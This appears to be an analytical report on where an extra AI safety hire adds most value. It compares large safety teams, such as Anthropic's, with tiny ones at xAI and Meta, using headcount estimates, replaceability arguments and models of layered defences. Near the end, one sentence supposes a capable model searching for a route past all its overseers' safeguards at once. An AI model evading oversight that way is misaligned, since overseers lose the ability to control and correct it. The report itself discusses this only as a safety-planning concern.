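# The marginal value of an AI safety hire at well-staffed and thinly staffed companies

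## What is the choice, and how many safety staff does each company have?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). Many researchers think these models could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or by pursuing goals their developers never intended. Each company employs some people to reduce these dangers, but a few have dozens or hundreds while others have had a handful.

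Suppose someone qualified for AI safety work has two offers. One is from a large team such as Anthropic's, with experienced colleagues, established projects and many strong applicants. If the candidate declines, somebody nearly as good will probably take the job. The other is from a company where a handful of people do all of the safety work. Published counts put the number at two or three at xAI and five in Meta's superintelligence group. That job may stay empty for months if the candidate declines, and the candidate has little idea whether management will listen. One argument for taking the second offer is that the first company would manage almost as well without this candidate. Whether the argument holds depends on how easily each company could find a replacement, what one researcher can do in a tiny team, and how large the teams really are.

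The choice between a well-staffed company (dozens to hundreds of safety staff) and a thinly staffed one (a handful) is a useful simplification because it isolates the effect of team size. Real candidates seldom face exactly this choice. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design Claude's character and its "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should behave. Carlsmith's alternative to joining a large safety team was working at a funder. For other people, it is working at a university, a non-profit or a government institute.

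### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to prevent serious harm from the company's AI models, by research or by building safeguards. Some of their work is exportable research, which means safety research that other companies can use once someone publishes or shares it. For example, Anthropic describes the mission of its Interpretability team as understanding how large language models work internally, as a foundation for safety. If that team works out how to spot a dangerous flaw from a model's internal calculations and publishes the method, engineers at Meta or xAI can try it on their own models the following week. Anthropic publishes a fair amount of material that might qualify. Its research site lists 35 posts from the Interpretability team, 38 from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do, and 25 from Societal Impacts,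 which studies how AI affects people.

Implementation work, by contrast, puts safeguards and tests into a company's own models and products. Only insiders can do it, because it requires access to unreleased models, training code and records of how customers misuse the product. Anthropic's staff therefore can't do it for xAI, however many papers Anthropic publishes. xAI's job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* describes the more routine end of this work. The manager oversees users' appeals, guides a team that labels data on risk scenarios and policy compliance, identifies new forms of abuse, and brings Grok into line with the company's rules.

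Many jobs mix the two. When a red team tests how well an unreleased model can hack, the result helps the company decide whether to release the model, and the test may be useful to everyone. Carlsmith's job is implementation work in that it shapes one company's model, but other developers could borrow from the constitution if they can read it. Even so, the employer matters to a candidate who would do publishable research mainly for the computing power, colleagues and freedom to publish it offers, while a candidate who would build and run safeguards is choosing whose models become safer.

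### Marginal value and counterfactual value

This report uses two measures of a hire's worth, which people often confuse. The first, marginal value, is what one more worker adds to the existing staff. If V(n) is the harm that a team of n people prevents, the marginal value of the next hire is V(n + 1) − V(n). This formula doesn't account for who would otherwise have taken the job.

The counterfactual value of a particular person taking a job is the difference between what happens if they take it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a 41st member would add ten units of prevented harm to a team of 40, so the marginal value of the hire is ten. If the candidate declines, the company will hire the runner-up, who would add nine. By accepting, the candidate therefore raises the team's output by one. The full counterfactual value also depends on how useful the runner-up's other work is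 and how useful the candidate's would have been. If a company has no acceptable runner-up, the job stays unfilled when the candidate declines, so accepting adds the full marginal value to that company's output.

So an offer can be worth little because the team is already so well staffed that one more person hardly helps, or because the applicants are so strong that it hardly matters who is hired. Headcounts are evidence only about the first reason, since even a tiny team might have a long list of applicants whom management has chosen not to hire.

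### The available counts

None of the published figures comes from a company's own staff register. The most detailed set is in McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a September 2025 forum post that estimates staff numbers at about 70 organisations working on technical AI safety. McAleese estimated 40 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in the alignment and safety group within Meta's superintelligence effort. The list omits xAI. A second list, for policy and governance work, adds 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

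These four companies' safety groups total 90 people, about 15% of the roughly 600 McAleese found doing technical safety work worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had 50, more than any of the companies.

The staff numbers are rough estimates. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese explained that an AI search tool, Gemini Deep Research, had helped to find the organisations, and that the staff estimates came from visiting their websites by hand. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and the names on its output, then made "an intuitive guess". For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the guess relied on research agendas and publications. This method could easily miss people whose work is never made public.

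Readers quickly objected that the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised at how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and McAleese agreed that they might be underestimates, since both companies had been growing fast and might have many staff who work on safety part of the time. A third noticed that McAleese's revisions of figures for past years were all upward, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. That inference is shaky because McAleese had also changed the method between editions. The newer edition assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the figures for early years but is not evidence about the current total.

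A much larger total appeared six months later in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Olson, 2026). The column offered "a rough estimate" of how AI companies divide their staff and suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a short news summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat adds that Olson did not define "safety" or disclose a counting method. It gives figures for two of the companies, roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The xAI figure matches a Washington Post report on the company's staff as of January 2026, which a press article on the website of Encode AI, an AI policy group, also cites.

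| Company | Safety staff | Date | Source | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical safety researchers, full-time equivalents |
| Google DeepMind | 30, plus 10 | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical safety researchers, plus governance staff |
| OpenAI | 15, plus 10 | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical safety researchers, plus governance staff |
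| OpenAI | about 200 | March 2026 | Mentat | "Safety" roles, undefined |
| Meta (superintelligence group only) | 5 | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical safety researchers, full-time equivalents |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | January 2026 | Washington Post, cited by Encode AI | People working on safety |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | about 373 | March 2026 | Olson, reported by Mentat | Full-time "safety" roles, undefined |

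All of these figures predate the second half of 2026. AI companies can change size quickly, and Meta has since hired senior safety researchers, so the table is a better guide to each team's rough size than to its current membership.

### Why the counts disagree

OpenAI has 15 safety researchers in one row of the table and about 200 safety staff in another. The two numbers almost certainly describe different groups, because the company is unlikely to have hired 185 such people in six months.

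Rough arithmetic on the totals supports the same conclusion. McAleese's technical figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85. Olson's total, which covers those three companies and the two or three people at xAI, is more than four times as large. McAleese estimated that the technical field was growing by 21% a year, and half a year at that rate turns 85 into about 94. Doubling that to allow for the most pessimistic reading of the undercount gives 188, and adding the 20 governance staff brings the total to a little over 200. That still leaves some 160 people to account for. Faster hiring at these companies than in the wider field could explain part of the gap, but most of the rest is probably due to differences in whom each author counted as safety staff.

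There is a lot of room for disagreement about who counts as safety staff. McAleese meant to include teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. A broader count could include red-teamers, the trust-and-safety staff who enforce a product's rules of use, and policy staff, all of whom Mentat mentions as possible members of Olson's 373. Anthropic has a Safeguards team and a Policy team, and a count of researchers would leave out many of their members. Much of the difference between counts comes from the distinction between exportable research and implementation work. People who publish are visible from outside, so a count based on publications and team pages will include them but tends to miss the people who build filters and answer abuse reports.

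A small count of safety staff can change a lot depending on which roles it includes. xAI's advertisement for a safety operations manager, for example, describes a team with members to mentor and evaluate. If xAI filled these posts, a broad definition would give it more than two or three safety staff. That definition would also raise the numbers at every competitor with a similar department, which is a reason to compare companies only within a single count.

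People who divide their time are also hard to count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* leaves out a researcher who spends half the week measuring models on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods (ways of making a model act as its developers intend), as McAleese acknowledged in reply to a critic. Reorganisations complicate the count too. OpenAI had a seven-person Mission Alignment team, whose task was to see that the company's work benefits humanity. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 after 16 months and moved its members to other parts of the company. Whether OpenAI lost seven safety staff depends on whether they counted as safety staff before and what they do now.

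With errors this large, parts of the companies' ranking are more reliable than the figures themselves. The gap between the well-staffed and thinly staffed companies remains under every correction anyone has proposed. McAleese would have had to miss 35 researchers at Meta's superintelligence group and none at Anthropic for the two to have been equal in September 2025, yet the known faults of the method apply to both. In the 2026 figures, OpenAI has at least 60 times as many safety staff as xAI. The order within the top group is much less certain. McAleese ranked OpenAI a distant third, but if Olson's 373 includes the 200 people at OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, and OpenAI comes first. We can confidently conclude only that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have at least dozens of safety staff, while xAI and Meta's superintelligence group each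 had fewer than ten at the last count.

One more person would have enlarged xAI's team by a third or a half, and Meta's by a fifth. At Anthropic the increase would be 2.5% if the team has 40 members, and about 0.6% if it has as many as 170. Both figures are so far below those for xAI and Meta that the fourfold uncertainty about Anthropic's team size makes little difference to the candidate's comparison. These percentages don't measure how much the additional hire would be worth.

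### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Olson's 373 people are about 3.4% of the workforce at the four companies. Mentat points out that the share varies widely between the companies. A team of three would make up 3.4% of xAI only if the company employed fewer than 90 people. But *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found xAI advertising 27 roles in human data alone, the work of labelling and grading material for training models. xAI's share must therefore have been far below the average.

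A large safety team can also be a small share of a company. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, so 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of the company and McAleese's 15 researchers would be 0.3%. OpenAI was planning to grow to 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If the safety staff stayed at 200, their share would drop to 2.5%. OpenAI would have to hire about 155 more to keep the share steady.

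Anthropic's share is harder to work out because estimates of its total staff also conflict. Intelligibberish gives about 1,500 employees in March 2026, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives roughly 5,000 in June. The company was growing quickly, but it seems unlikely to have tripled in three months, so one of the figures is probably out of date or uses a different definition. McAleese's 40 researchers would be 2.7% of the smaller total and 0.8% of the larger. The calculation means little for Meta, because most of its tens of thousands of employees have nothing to do with its most advanced models. Five researchers are a negligible fraction of that total whatever the state of safety work in the superintelligence group.

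Job advertisements give some indication of where the shares of safety staff are heading. Denain and Hutcheson report that in early March 2026, sales and related roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic, up from 17% a year before, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. All research roles together made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and safety research can be only part of that. Denain and Hutcheson caution that advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill but reveal little about its current staff, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Safeguards engineers may also be counted outside research. Still, at companies that recruit mainly salespeople, the share of safety staff will fall even while their safety teams grow.

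The count of safety staff determines how many colleagues a newcomer would have and how much of the obvious work others have already taken on. The share gives a rough idea of how many products and releases each safety worker must cover. It may also be weak evidence of leadership support, meaning how willing those in charge are to give safety staff computing power, information and a say in releases. The evidence is weak because a company can overrule a large safety team or give a small one a veto.

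## How does the replaceability argument work?

Career advisers call a candidate replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the job about as well if the candidate turned it down. The case for joining a thinly staffed company relies on an old argument about replaceability. An organisation that helped to popularise the argument has since abandoned its simplest form, for reasons that apply directly to the choice between a team like Anthropic's and one like xAI's.

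### The argument in career advice

One early use of the argument was to defend taking jobs that seem harmful. *The replaceability effect*, a post by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, used investment banking as its example. It assumed for the sake of argument that banking does harm, and asked whether becoming a banker is therefore wrong. Someone who appeals to replaceability can answer that the bank would fill the job anyway, so a new recruit adds little to the harm. The recruit can also give away much of a salary that the next applicant would probably have kept.

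MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, gave replaceability as one of four reasons why a well-paid job combined with donations might do more good than working for a charity. On this view, a charity worker mostly does what the next applicant would have done, while a donor pays for things that would not otherwise happen. The argument for joining a thinly staffed safety team is similar, because it also favors going where nobody else would do the work.

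If taken to its limit, this reasoning makes hardly any job at a good organisation worth accepting. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by co-founder Benjamin Todd, responded to readers who had taken it that far. It describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise, so the true impact is less than 100 lives saved. Todd still accepted this, but people had gone from "less" to "almost nothing", and were using the argument both to excuse harmful jobs and to dismiss useful ones. Even if someone's true impact is half of what it appears to be, a large benefit or harm is still large.

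80,000 Hours gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person with the offer was the top candidate and may be much better than the next. And whoever would otherwise have taken the job can do something useful elsewhere. The article ended with an apology for sometimes having suggested, in the organisation's early days, that people need only compare themselves with their replacement. Todd feared that this had put some readers off high-impact employers, including 80,000 Hours itself. A candidate who turns down Anthropic because somebody else would do the job could be making the same mistake.

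*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a master's thesis, calls the comparison between a worker and their immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". This comparison leaves out what the thesis calls the "Iteration Effect". The person who would have been hired takes another job instead, which pushes a third person into a different job, and so on. Todd's "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up the effects at every step of this chain.

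### The full comparison

In the simple version, suppose the candidate would prevent 100 units of harm at the large team, and the runner-up would prevent 90. At the small team, the candidate would prevent 50, perhaps because they would have fewer colleagues and less computing power, and the post would stay empty if they declined. Joining the large team then prevents an additional 100 − 90 = 10 units, while joining the small team prevents an additional 50. The candidate therefore makes five times as much difference at the small team, even though they would get only half as much done there.

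This calculation leaves out whatever the runner-up does after losing the job. To include it, let A be the candidate's output at the large team, R the runner-up's output in the same job, B the candidate's output at the small team, and D the runner-up's output elsewhere if the candidate displaces them. The two people's combined output is:

- A + D if the candidate joins the large team
- R + B if the candidate joins the small team

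The large team is the better choice when A + D > R + B, which rearranges to D > B − (A − R).

In the example, the right-hand side is 50 − 10 = 40. If the displaced runner-up produces 60 at, say, a university, the total is 160 with the candidate at the large team and 140 with the candidate at the small one. If the runner-up leaves safety work, the totals are 100 and 140. The two choices tie when the runner-up would produce 40 elsewhere.

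The simple version is the full comparison with D, the value the runner-up would produce if not hired, set to zero. It gives the right answer if the runner-up would otherwise do nothing useful. In every other case, it overstates the small team's advantage by D.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) expressed the same idea as a ratio. Todd's "replaceability factor" is a worker's true impact divided by their apparent impact. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but really adds 10 has a factor of 10%. Confusingly, a low factor means that the doctor is easy to replace. If accepting the job at the large team adds 10 there and frees the runner-up to produce 60 elsewhere, the candidate's factor is 70%. At the small team the factor is 100%. But 70% of 100 is more than 100% of 50, so a candidate can be much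 harder to replace at the small team and still do more good at the large one.

D is harder to estimate than the other quantities because the runner-up may displace someone in turn. Suppose the university would otherwise have hired a third person, who would have produced 55 there and now finds work worth only 30. Displacement then adds 60 − 55 + 30 = 35 instead of 60, and the small team is the better choice by 5 units. The chain ends when someone leaves the field or takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

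### Where displaced runner-ups go

In the podcast from Koehler and colleagues, Todd argued that the possibilities tend to balance. Either nobody could have replaced the worker, who then adds their full output, or somebody could have, and that person is free to do other work. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, objected that the freed person may have nowhere to go. If a field has only a hundred good jobs and the candidate takes the hundredth, the next person gets none. Todd agreed that this would make people more replaceable, but said that anyone shut out can still take an ordinary job and donate part of the salary. In the example, those donations would have to achieve 40 units, nearly half of what the runner-up would have produced at the large team, to change the result.

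There are no public figures on what happens to people who come second for safety jobs at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from training programmes. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do four months of safety research under Anthropic's staff. Besides the fellows it has hired, Anthropic reports helping many more into full-time safety work at other organisations.

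If the runner-up has a 75% chance of staying in the field and would produce 60 there, D averages 45, barely above the break-even value of 40. The 75% is also probably too high for this purpose, since it includes people who got the job they most wanted, and some of those who stayed will have displaced others. But someone who came second for a job at Anthropic is likely to be a stronger candidate than the average graduate of a training programme, and so to have better alternatives.

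The candidate and the runner-up may also disagree about what is worth doing. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who takes a competitive job may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people they displace. By taking the job, a candidate worried about models escaping human control might free a runner-up to study biased outputs. If the runner-up values that work at 60 and the candidate values it at 15, the candidate should use 15 in their own calculation. If the runner-up would take a job making models more powerful, some candidates would use a negative number.

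### Is the large team's headcount fixed?

The replaceability argument assumes that the large team has a fixed number of places, so that hiring the candidate keeps the runner-up out. Kuhn pointed out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't hire that way. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, takes as many qualified people as it can find, so a new recruit there takes nobody's place. Kuhn calls this threshold hiring, because the firm sets a bar and hires everyone above it.

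If a large safety team hires like this, the runner-up gets a job whether or not the candidate accepts. The totals become 100 + 90 = 190 with the candidate at the large team and 90 + 50 = 140 with the candidate at the small one. The large team wins by 50, which is simply the difference between what the candidate would produce in the two jobs. (This supposes that neither hire makes the other less useful, which depends on how output changes with team size.)

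Most employers probably fall somewhere between a fixed headcount and a pure bar. Let p be the probability that the candidate's acceptance keeps the runner-up out. The large team's lead is then (A − B) − p(R − D). If the runner-up would leave the field, the lead is 50 − 90p, which is positive when p is below about 56%. If the runner-up would produce 60 elsewhere, the lead is positive at any value of p. In this example, the small team comes out ahead only if the large team has a fairly rigid headcount and its runner-up has poor alternatives.

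Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's headcount can grow. Anthropic announced the Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people beginning in March 2025, and by autumn 2026 more than 200 had taken part. In a job advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By autumn 2026, it reported that over 35% had joined to work full-time on AI safety. The company doesn't specify how many of the 200 belonged to completed cohorts. If 150 did, more than 50 joined, which exceeds McAleese's September 2025 estimate of 40 people for Anthropic's entire technical safety staff.

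The company has clearly been adding places, but a growing team can still have a cap. If managers may hire 20 people this year and 40 the next, each person hired this year keeps somebody else out until the next year's budget. Managers' time can also limit hiring, even where money doesn't. In 2020 Koehler and colleagues described organisational capacity, including the ability to train and manage newcomers, as one of the main bottlenecks in the causes they followed. In the same conversation, Todd gave technical AI safety as an example of threshold hiring, because groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had money to spare and anyone good enough could usually get a job. So many people may now be trying to enter the field that this is no longer true.

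Outsiders can easily confuse a hiring standard with a limit on the number of hires. Todd's example was a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, a funder, in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Open Philanthropy gave 12 of them trials lasting several months and hired five. Since it had billions of dollars, Todd inferred that it would have hired a sixth person if it had found one who met its standard. But Todd didn't know the organisation's actual reasons, and acknowledged that training people takes a lot of resources. A strict budget for new staff could also have led to five hires.

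### What the applicant numbers show

No AI company publishes an acceptance rate for its safety jobs, and Anthropic doesn't publish the acceptance rate or number of applicants for its Fellows Program. The 40% of fellows who received job offers had already passed an application, reference checks, technical assessments and interviews, so the figure can't be used to estimate an ordinary applicant's chances.

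The most detailed public figures are for MATS. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and 804 reached the final stage, in which mentors reviewed applicants for their own projects. The mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

For the replaceability argument, those 63 matter far more than the roughly 2,000 people whom no mentor ranked, because mentors were willing to consider taking them but gave the places to others. MATS had one of these runners-up for every two offers, so it could easily have replaced any single fellow who declined. But growing by half would have used up the waiting list, and growing further would have meant lowering its bar.

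These figures are only a rough guide to a company's applicants. MATS offers a few months of training, and far fewer people may qualify for a senior post at a company. But the two pools overlap. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups that fellows can work with, and some people on the waiting list have probably applied to AI companies too.

### Would the small team's post stay empty?

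The 50 units at the small team assume that the job would otherwise stay empty, which is just as hard to check. Neither xAI nor Meta publishes the number of applicants for its safety jobs, and a vacancy open for months may still attract someone eventually. Suppose the candidate would produce 50 units over two years, but the company would otherwise find someone equally good after six months. The candidate then adds only six months of work, or 12.5 units. Leaving aside what the later recruit would have done instead, the break-even value of D falls from 40 to 2.5, so almost any useful work by the displaced runner-up would favour the large team.

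Some jobs are created only for a particular person. A manager with no advertised vacancy may fund a post for a respected researcher, and drop the idea if that researcher declines. In that case the full 50 units depend on the candidate, as the simple version assumes. But if a researcher is impressive enough for xAI to create a post, Anthropic may well create one too. The candidate would then displace nobody at either company, and the comparison is between 100 and 50.

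A post can also be empty because management isn't trying very hard to fill it. The candidate would still be irreplaceable in the argument's sense, since nobody else would be doing the job. But someone hired by such a company might not be able to produce anything close to 50 units.

Candidates can find out some of this by asking a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggested. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, another forum post, recommends raising the subject with the hiring manager, and also applying for useful jobs outside the most popular organisations, where a hire is likely to be less replaceable. A manager who wants to recruit someone has a reason to tell them they are hard to replace, so a specific answer ("we would leave the post open until spring") is better evidence than a flattering one.

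### How far ahead is the first choice?

The remaining assumption is the ten-unit gap between the candidate and the runner-up. The gap might be smaller for a job with a thousand applicants, because many of them could be bunched near the top. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicants in a spreadsheet and found that whether this happens depends on how ability varies.

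If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as the pool grows and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap can widen as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. The top candidates for the most competitive jobs could then be the hardest to replace. 80,000 Hours suspected that ability in research is closer to log-normal but was very unsure. It also warned that people who would be terrible at a job, or are overqualified for it, seldom apply, which narrows the differences among those who do.

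A fast-growing team hires more than one applicant. If it picks ten and one declines, the eleventh gets in. In the log-normal version of the model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The tenth applicant is therefore almost perfectly replaceable, though the first may not be, and few candidates know where they ranked.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of leaders from effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Respondents estimated how much money their organisation would need to receive to be indifferent between hiring its first choice and its second. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. For leaving the post empty, the figures were $272,222 and $1,450,000. By these estimates,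 the second choice was worth about two-thirds as much as the first. If the runner-up in the example produced 67 instead of 90, the gap would be 33 and the break-even value of D would drop to 17.

These averages are shaky because individual answers varied by a factor of a hundred or more, and a few very high ones can dominate a mean. Respondents also complained that the questions were hard to understand. Rethink Priorities calculated the ratio between each person's two answers and took the median. By that measure, leaving a post empty was about five times as bad as hiring the second choice at junior level, and four times as bad at senior level. That makes the runner-up worth 80% or 75% of the first choice, and puts the break-even value at 30 or 25. None of the figures is specific to AI companies' safety teams. Todd, discussing similar organisations in the podcast from Koehler and colleagues,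 thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the next. That would put the runner-up at 50 and the break-even value at zero, so the large team would do at least as well as the small one even if the runner-up gave up safety work.

Employers may believe in larger gaps between applicants than they can detect. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings for three groups of fellows. MATS concluded that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". In a summary of the wider analysis, MATS (2026) reported that coding test scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

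Each group had only 55 to 67 fellows, and only people who had already done well in selection had ratings to compare. Companies that use long interviews and work trials should judge candidates more accurately. But errors of judgement still shrink the real difference between an employer's first and second choices, as 80,000 Hours confirmed by adding random errors to its model. If the two are equally good on average, the break-even value of D rises to 50. The candidate then has to ask whether the runner-up's next-best job would be worth more than the post at the small team.

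## Does each extra researcher add less to a large safety team?

Even an irreplaceable candidate might add little to a large team, because its staff may already cover the most valuable work. In late 2024 Mark Xu, an alignment researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argued in a short post on the forum LessWrong that too many safety researchers might be going to Anthropic and too few to Google DeepMind. Those two companies are much closer in size than Anthropic and xAI, but the replies raised most of the questions that apply to both comparisons.

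### The case for Google DeepMind

Xu thought Google DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it has many talented staff and owns a lot of computers. Anthropic rented its computing power and could run into trouble if a supplier such as Amazon kept the machines for a competing project. If Google DeepMind did build the most capable models, the quality of its safety team would matter a great deal.

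Xu also suspected that candidates were choosing badly. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, but they may be needed more elsewhere. Xu had heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though Xu had no first-hand evidence. Some people may also have chosen by location, because Google DeepMind had only recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area.

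Xu conceded that researchers at Google DeepMind might get less done because they would face more internal politics and bureaucracy. That would be a serious drawback if a researcher's impact came mostly from their own research, which Xu considered possible but not very plausible.

One commenter replied that it might be good to have many strong researchers in one place, where they can learn from and criticise each other's work. They also guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power, and doubted that a company as large and bureaucratic as Google DeepMind would be easy to influence. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, had spent tens of hours trying to learn about both companies' cultures and how to influence them, and believed that Google DeepMind was too far gone to fix. Arnold thought Anthropic's safety culture wasn't good enough either but might become so,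 and that having one company with a good safety culture would be better than having none.

Another commenter pointed out that published alignment research is useful wherever someone does it. Two people on Google DeepMind's safety staff replied and encouraged readers to apply.

Later reports give some support to the claim about resources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find resources harder to get, though this is second-hand and comes from people the author knows. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool machine-learning systems, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. Willison (2025) attributes the move partly to frustration over the difficulty of publishing research at Google DeepMind. *Career Update*, by Carlini, describes well over twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic staff, from the co-founders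 to junior researchers, but warns that other recruits might not get the same assurances he did.

Google DeepMind has lost well-known researchers outside safety too. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026. If researchers are leaving for places where they can publish more or run larger experiments, they may prefer Anthropic because they can do more useful work there, and not only because of the bias that Xu suspected.

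### Logarithmic returns

A common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that a team's output grows with the logarithm of its size. Every doubling then adds the same amount, so growing from 3 people to 6 helps as much as growing from 100 to 200. Returns could diminish this way if a team does its most valuable projects first and leaves the less promising ones for later hires.

If V(n) = ln n, the next hire adds ln((n + 1)/n), which is close to 1/n for a large team:

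- The 4th member adds ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288.
- The 101st member adds ln(101/100) ≈ 0.010.

The 4th member therefore adds about 29 times as much as the 101st. In the worked example of the replaceability argument, a candidate would produce 100 units at the large team and 50 at the small one. Under logarithmic returns alone, 100 units at the large team would mean nearly 2,900 at the small one. The example's figures make sense only if colleagues, computing power and leadership support make a researcher at the large team vastly more productive.

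The effect is much weaker in Xu's comparison. If Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind has 30, as McAleese estimated for September 2025, one more person adds only about a third more at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. A modest advantage in computing power or freedom to publish at Anthropic could cancel that out. A sixth researcher at Meta's superintelligence group would add about seven times as much as a 41st at Anthropic, a difference that is harder to offset.

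The factor of 29 depends heavily on the choice of curve. If output grows with the square root of team size, which also has diminishing returns, the 4th member adds only about five times as much as the 101st. The logarithm also has the absurd implication that the first hire is infinitely valuable. Using ln(n + 1) instead avoids this and lowers the ratio to about 23. Nobody has measured the real curve for a company's safety team.

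Logarithmic returns are most plausible for work that people can divide up and do separately. If ten red-teamers are looking for ways to make a model give dangerous answers, the eleventh will probably rediscover some of their findings. Extra people also add less when labelling data or handling users' appeals, because the first few deal with the most serious cases. Many of these jobs are what the economist Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, calls "foolproof", meaning that two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. Even a small company can easily replace an excellent candidate in such a job if it can afford to hire two mediocre ones.

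For exportable research, the company's headcount may be the wrong number to put into the formula. If a new method for detecting deception is useful to every developer once published, the relevant team is the whole field, which McAleese put at roughly 600 technical researchers. One more person then adds ln(601/600) to the field's output whether they work at Anthropic or xAI, and the factor of 29 no longer applies. It applies in full only to implementation work, where the work of Anthropic's staff doesn't directly benefit xAI's model.

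### Layers of defence

Safety researchers often compare their methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, used this image to describe Google DeepMind's plan to combine many imperfect techniques. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the same case for the whole field, arguing that one brilliant idea won't solve the problem and that developers need defences both before and after releasing a model.

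Suppose a company faces 100 points of risk, and each layer independently stops half of whatever reaches it. Layer n then removes 100 × 0.5ⁿ points, so the first removes 50, the second 25 and the fifth about 3. The fifth layer removes an eighth as much as the second, a much steeper decline than under logarithmic returns, where the fifth hire adds almost a third as much as the second.

The layers might be training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on users' messages, a filter on the model's answers, a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, and staff who investigate them. If xAI had none of these, someone who built a basic filter there could remove far more risk than someone who added a sixth layer at Anthropic. But the points are percentages of each company's own risk. If, without safeguards, Anthropic's models could do sixteen times as much harm as xAI's because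 they were more capable or had more users, Anthropic's fifth layer would prevent as much harm as xAI's first.

A new hire may also improve an existing layer of defence rather than add a new one. For example, one engineer might raise the share of attacks that a filter stops from 50% to 60%. This reduces the share of attacks that succeed by 10 percentage points if the filter is the company's only defence, but by only about 0.6 points if it is one of five such layers.

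These calculations assume that the layers fail independently, which is often false. Two filters may use the same underlying model and miss the same unusual phrasing. One manager may be able to switch off several safeguards before a product launch. A capable model trying to evade its overseers can search for a route through all the layers at once.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 points come from dangers that pass through every ordinary layer, and that each layer still stops half of the rest. Five layers now leave almost 13 points of risk instead of 3. A sixth ordinary layer would remove only 1.4 points, and adding more could never bring the total below 10. But someone who found a way to stop half of the dangers that ordinary layers miss, and nothing else, would remove 5 points, which is more than the fifth layer removed when all failures were independent.

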